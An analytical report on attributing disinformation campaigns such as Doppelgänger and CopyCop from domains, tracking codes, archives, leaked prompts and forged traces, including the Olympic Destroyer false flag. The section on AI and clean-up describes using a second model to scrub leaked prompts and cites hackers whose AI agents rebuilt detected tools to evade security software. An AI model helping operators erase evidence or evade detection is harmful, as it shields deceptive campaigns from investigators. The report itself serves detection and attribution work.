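Doppelgänger has cloned the websites of outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and the *Guardian* since 2022, and also runs sites under invented names. On 4 September 2024 the US Department of Justice seized more than thirty of its domains, which it attributed to two Russian organisations, the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacements, most of them online within 24 hours. The replacements published at the same pace as before.

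The replacements had the old names with new endings. For example, 50statesoflie.com became 50statesoflie.cc. They had the same Google Analytics IDs as the seized sites, and some pages still linked to images and videos on the seized domains. The operators had also moved their articles across, including some from March 2022.

DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) examined 48 of the operation's domains from 2022 onwards. The operators had spread them over at least five registrars and 34 IP addresses, hid many of the servers behind Cloudflare, and used almost no Russian hosting. They were careful with these easily changed traces but kept the names, presumably because readers and old posts already used them.

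DomainTools describes the migration as planned and believes the operators stockpiled domains in advance. DFRLab's dates fit a quick reaction better, since the twelve sites were created within a day of the seizure and some were registered seconds apart. The operators must still have had a copy of their articles ready.

A domain name that reappears under a new ending does not by itself justify the very high confidence that DomainTools places in such links, because anyone can register the name. Unknown people have since taken over rrn.world, the operation's former main address, and use it to expose the people behind Doppelgänger. The link to the 2024 replacements is strong because a stranger would have needed to copy the names, the Analytics IDs and years of articles within a day of the seizure.

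Changes of hosting can also be incomplete. Qurium (2024), an organisation that investigates online attacks, listed the networks hosting some of the domains Doppelgänger used to redirect readers. Most of the networks changed in late March 2024, but one was listed both before and after.

### Why the same mistakes recur

In 2023 researchers exposed fox8, a group of fake Twitter personas that probably used ChatGPT. They warned that the operators of other such bots "may not be as careless", according to Tech Policy Press. Some operators are surely more careful, and investigators are least likely to find them. But the operators who have been found have had several reasons not to become more careful.

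The first is volume. At one minute per article, one person would have needed about eight working weeks to read the 19,000 articles in CopyCop's first batch, and that work would have removed much of the saving from using AI.

Most of these articles also matter little to the operators, because they only make a site look like a newspaper until the operators need it for an invented story. Of the 35 American-themed sites, only six had carried such a story or appeared in social media posts by September 2025. A leaked prompt in an article that nobody reads harms the operation only if an investigator finds it.

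Exposure then does little harm to the operators. New domains are cheap, and Dougan lives in Moscow, out of reach of American police. Contractors may care even less about exposure than their clients do, particularly if they are paid by the article. DFRLab suggests that Doppelgänger also serves as a "lightning rod" that draws attention away from more covert Russian work. If so, its sponsors may not mind when researchers find it, but this is hard to test because a careless operation would look the same.

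### Archives and lost evidence

A trace that an operator deletes is still evidence if somebody saved it. Recorded Future's reports link to copies of CopyCop's articles on public web archives, so readers can check a leaked prompt after the site goes offline. Dougan shared a new CopyCop site on his Telegram channel and later deleted the post, but the Internet Archive has a copy. Icard and colleagues also published their whole collection of articles.

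A screenshot of a web page is easy to fake and omits the page's source code. A copy made by an independent archive shows what the page contained on a certain date and usually includes the source code, which contains tracking codes and image names. A collection of article texts preserves prompt leaks but not tracking codes. None of these copies includes the server's login records, which only the hosting company or the operator has.

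Removing a campaign can destroy evidence. After CopyCop's first exposure, several of its British and French sites went offline. When a government seizes a domain, visitors can no longer see the site, although the government may get records that outsiders could not. DFRLab matched the tracking codes on Doppelgänger's new sites to those on the seized ones by using a commercial database that had stored the old codes. Investigators who find a network need to archive its pages, certificates and registration data before reporting it to anyone who might take it down.

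### What AI does to the cost of cleaning up

An operator no longer needs eight weeks to check 19,000 articles, because a second model can read each draft and delete anything that looks like an instruction or a comment. The checking model may leave remarks of its own, however. Checking should take less computing time than writing the drafts did, since models read text much faster than they write it. The script that runs the checks could also give every site its own design and rename every image. So far, CopyCop's operators seem either not to have added such a check or to have one that works badly.

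Anthropic describes hackers whose AI agents rebuilt tools that had been detected, and concludes that AI has shifted the burden to defenders, "at least in theory". This conclusion applies only partly to influence campaigns. The hackers could test each new version against security software and learn at once whether it evaded detection. An operator who removes traces from a website gets no such feedback, because investigators' methods may stay secret until they publish. An agent also cannot remove a trace from an archive. Some traces come from things the operator needs, such as a bank account for advertising income, and editing text does not hide them. If the agents run on a commercial model, its provider may also see them removing traces.

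AI is therefore likely to reduce prompt leaks, stray foreign words and identical templates first. Payments, logins and contracts should last longer as evidence, but outsiders can rarely see them.

### A fake error message

Attribution from traces assumes that the traces are real. On 18 June 2024 an X account called hisvault.eth posted what looked like an error message from a bot. It contained the label "RU", a notice that the bot's ChatGPT credits had run out, and an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English. The Daily Dot quoted one user who attributed the bot to the FSB.

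The message was a hoax, and OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concluded that someone had apparently written it by hand. The text imitated JSON but was not valid, and it got the model's name wrong. Outsiders could see both errors, but a badly written bot might also print a garbled message. OpenAI had better evidence because it found the ChatGPT account used to write the X account's earlier replies. The user was probably in the United States and had mostly told the model to be argumentative about topics ranging from motorcycles to whether the world is flat.

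The X account did post AI-generated text, but the evidence about who ran it was false. The original post got three likes and five reposts, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. OpenAI suggests that the hoax appealed to people who already believed Russian trolls were inept. Real prompt leaks had made that belief reasonable.

A more careful hoaxer would have copied a real error message. Alethea's test found identical wording, so the apology probably came from Gemini, but the account may have posted it deliberately.

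A simpler forgery appeared on X in June 2026. The picture seemed to show a Truth Social post by Donald Trump that read "Our API service is currently unavailable", which implied that AI wrote the president's posts. Payne (2026), in *Trump's Truth Social Account Did NOT Make Post About API Service*, searched the account and an independent archive of Trump's posts and found no such post. The picture also had grey patches around the name and text, and no time stamp. An archive can expose a forgery this way only if it saves nearly every post soon after publication.

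### The copied header in Olympic Destroyer

The best-documented planted trace comes from hacking. On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers used for the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers soon found that its code resembled the work of several groups. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) did not name a culprit and warned that the mixture might be deliberate. SecurityWeek reported clues pointing to North Korea, China and Russia.

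The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's software adds a small block of data called the Rich header to the programs it builds, listing the tools used. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware. According to Security Affairs, the security company Kaspersky did not find the pattern in any other file it knew, harmless or malicious.

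Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, explains how its analysts exposed the forgery:

1. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft programming tool from the 1990s.
2. The program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that tool came out.
3. Its start-up code was of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.
4. A program built with the 2010 tool would have had a completely different header, so somebody must have copied this one from the Lazarus file.

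The analysts also found a second version of the malware, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the hotels in Pyeongchang. Its header was genuine, probably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

When a match occurs in no other known file, coincidence is unlikely, but anyone willing to copy the header can produce the match deliberately. Kaspersky's analysts were cautious from the start because the match "seemed too good to be true". A conflict between the header and the program's own code exposed the forgery, and the attackers could not have disguised that conflict without rebuilding the program.

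In October, the UK government (2020) said that a unit of the GRU had tried to disguise itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* announced an indictment accusing two of the officers of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The charges remain accusations until a court rules on them.

### Which traces are cheap to fake

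The pyramid ranks traces by how hard they are to drop, but even a high-ranking trace may be easy to copy. An operator may lose income by giving up an advertising code, but a forger can copy that code from the page's source. The hardest traces to plant require the forger to control both things they connect.

| Trace | What a forger needs | What could expose the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked prompt or error message | A keyboard | The AI company's records |
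| Tracking code, image name or author's email hash | A copy of the other site's public source | Registration, hosting or payment records that don't match |
| Foreign words, posting hours | Some knowledge of the country | Slips elsewhere in the material |
| Entry on a shared certificate | Control of both domains | Registrar's records |
| Administrator's login name | Control of the site | The hosting company's connection records |

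Multiple traces guard against forgery only if one forger could not have copied them all. In the earlier example, the possibility of copying reduced the probability that two sites with the same advertising code have a common operator to about 5 percent. If the sites also share a statistics code, the probability stays near 5 percent, because a forger who copied one code from the page could easily have copied the other. Suppose instead that one certificate covers both sites, which is true of 40 percent of pairs with a common operator and one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, a likelihood ratio of 4,000. If the certificate is independent of the copied code, the probability rises to 99.5 percent.

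A trace is easier to forge once it is publicly known. Before May 2024, few people outside CopyCop could have known that its image names repeated the headlines of copied articles. Anyone can now imitate this habit, so it is stronger evidence on a page archived before that date than on a new site. The same will be true of the random file names that DFRLab found on eighteen Armenian sites. Forgers can also learn to copy a watermark by studying a model's output, but they can plant a leaked prompt without doing so.

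### Whether to publish the method

Publishing a trace can weaken it as evidence, because the operator may drop it and others may copy it. But if investigators keep it secret, nobody else can check their conclusion or help them recognise the campaign. The security company HarfangLab notes that Doppelgänger has continued despite years of public reports, but that those reports now help governments, companies and civil society recognise it faster.

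Investigators differ in how much they disclose. Kaspersky explained the forged header in detail, but one of its researchers told Dark Reading in *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* that the team had found other clues and would not disclose them for now. DomainTools published its predictions. It expects new clones to combine a newspaper's name with endings such as ".media" or ".today", or with additions such as "-live", and recommends watching the public certificate logs for them. Doppelgänger's operators can read this too, but they cannot depart far from the pattern without making their clones less convincing.

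That suggests a rule based on how much operators lose by dropping a trace. Investigators lose little by publishing traces that operators cannot easily give up, or whose loss hurts them, as the loss of Matomo hurt CopyCop. They have more reason to hold back a trace that operators can easily change, such as a file-naming habit, while it is still leading them to new sites. Holding one back also helps investigators detect forgeries, much as police keep a detail of a crime secret to test confessions. If a new site has only the published traces, it may be an imitation. But outsiders must take any conclusion based on the secret trace on trust, as they already do with the conclusions of platforms and AI companies.
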